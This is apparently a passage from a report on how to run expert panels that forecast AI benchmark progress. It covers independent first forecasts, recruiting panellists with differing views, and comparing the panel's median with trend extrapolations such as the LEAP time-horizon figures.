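A chart of past scores might help forecasters more than a single number. Epoch AI found that respondents with mid-range forecasts for RE-Bench tended to rely on past rates of improvement, but apparently used different data and so reached different answers. Many of those with the lowest forecasts gave no real reason, and one called their own answer a naive guess. A chart would at least have given everyone the same trend to start from. Nobody has compared forecasts made with and without a chart in these surveys.

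Members can also answer the question both ways, giving a date and a probability by a fixed year. The surveys of AI researchers show that the wording affects the answers, but they don't show whether reconciling the two answers makes people's forecasts more accurate.

#### Who answers, and in what order

Members should write down their own forecasts before they see anyone else's. The Zurich experiment supports this for factual questions. The 2022 tournament also collected individual AI forecasts first, but it had no comparison group that began with discussion. Asking for reasons along with the numbers keeps the main benefit of discussion, since one member may know about a result the others have missed.

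Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, but different professions do not guarantee different forecasts. The four professions in LEAP gave similar medians. Recruiting people with different opinions may work better. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI early and people who expected it late forecast different benchmark scores but were about equally accurate, so including both groups made the forecasts more varied without clearly reducing accuracy.

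#### Checking against a trend

After a panel answers, the organiser can compare its median forecast with a simple extrapolation. When LEAP asked about the 80% time horizon on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. If it kept doubling every 212 days, the rate for the 50% horizon from 2019 to 2025, it would reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. At the faster rate since 2024, a doubling every 118 days, it would reach 6.7 hours. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. From this comparison, the organisers could have seen that the panel was in effect forecasting a return to the slower trend, and asked its members why.

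*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes a similar check in an AI forecasting system from the company Cassi. The system makes its own forecast, compares it with the market price and reconsiders if the two differ greatly, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. Cassi does not recalibrate the results, because it found that current models are broadly well calibrated.

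An extrapolated trend should not automatically replace the pool's forecast. In 2022, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt came much closer to predicting the next year's record on the MATH benchmark than an extrapolation of the previous year's gain would have.
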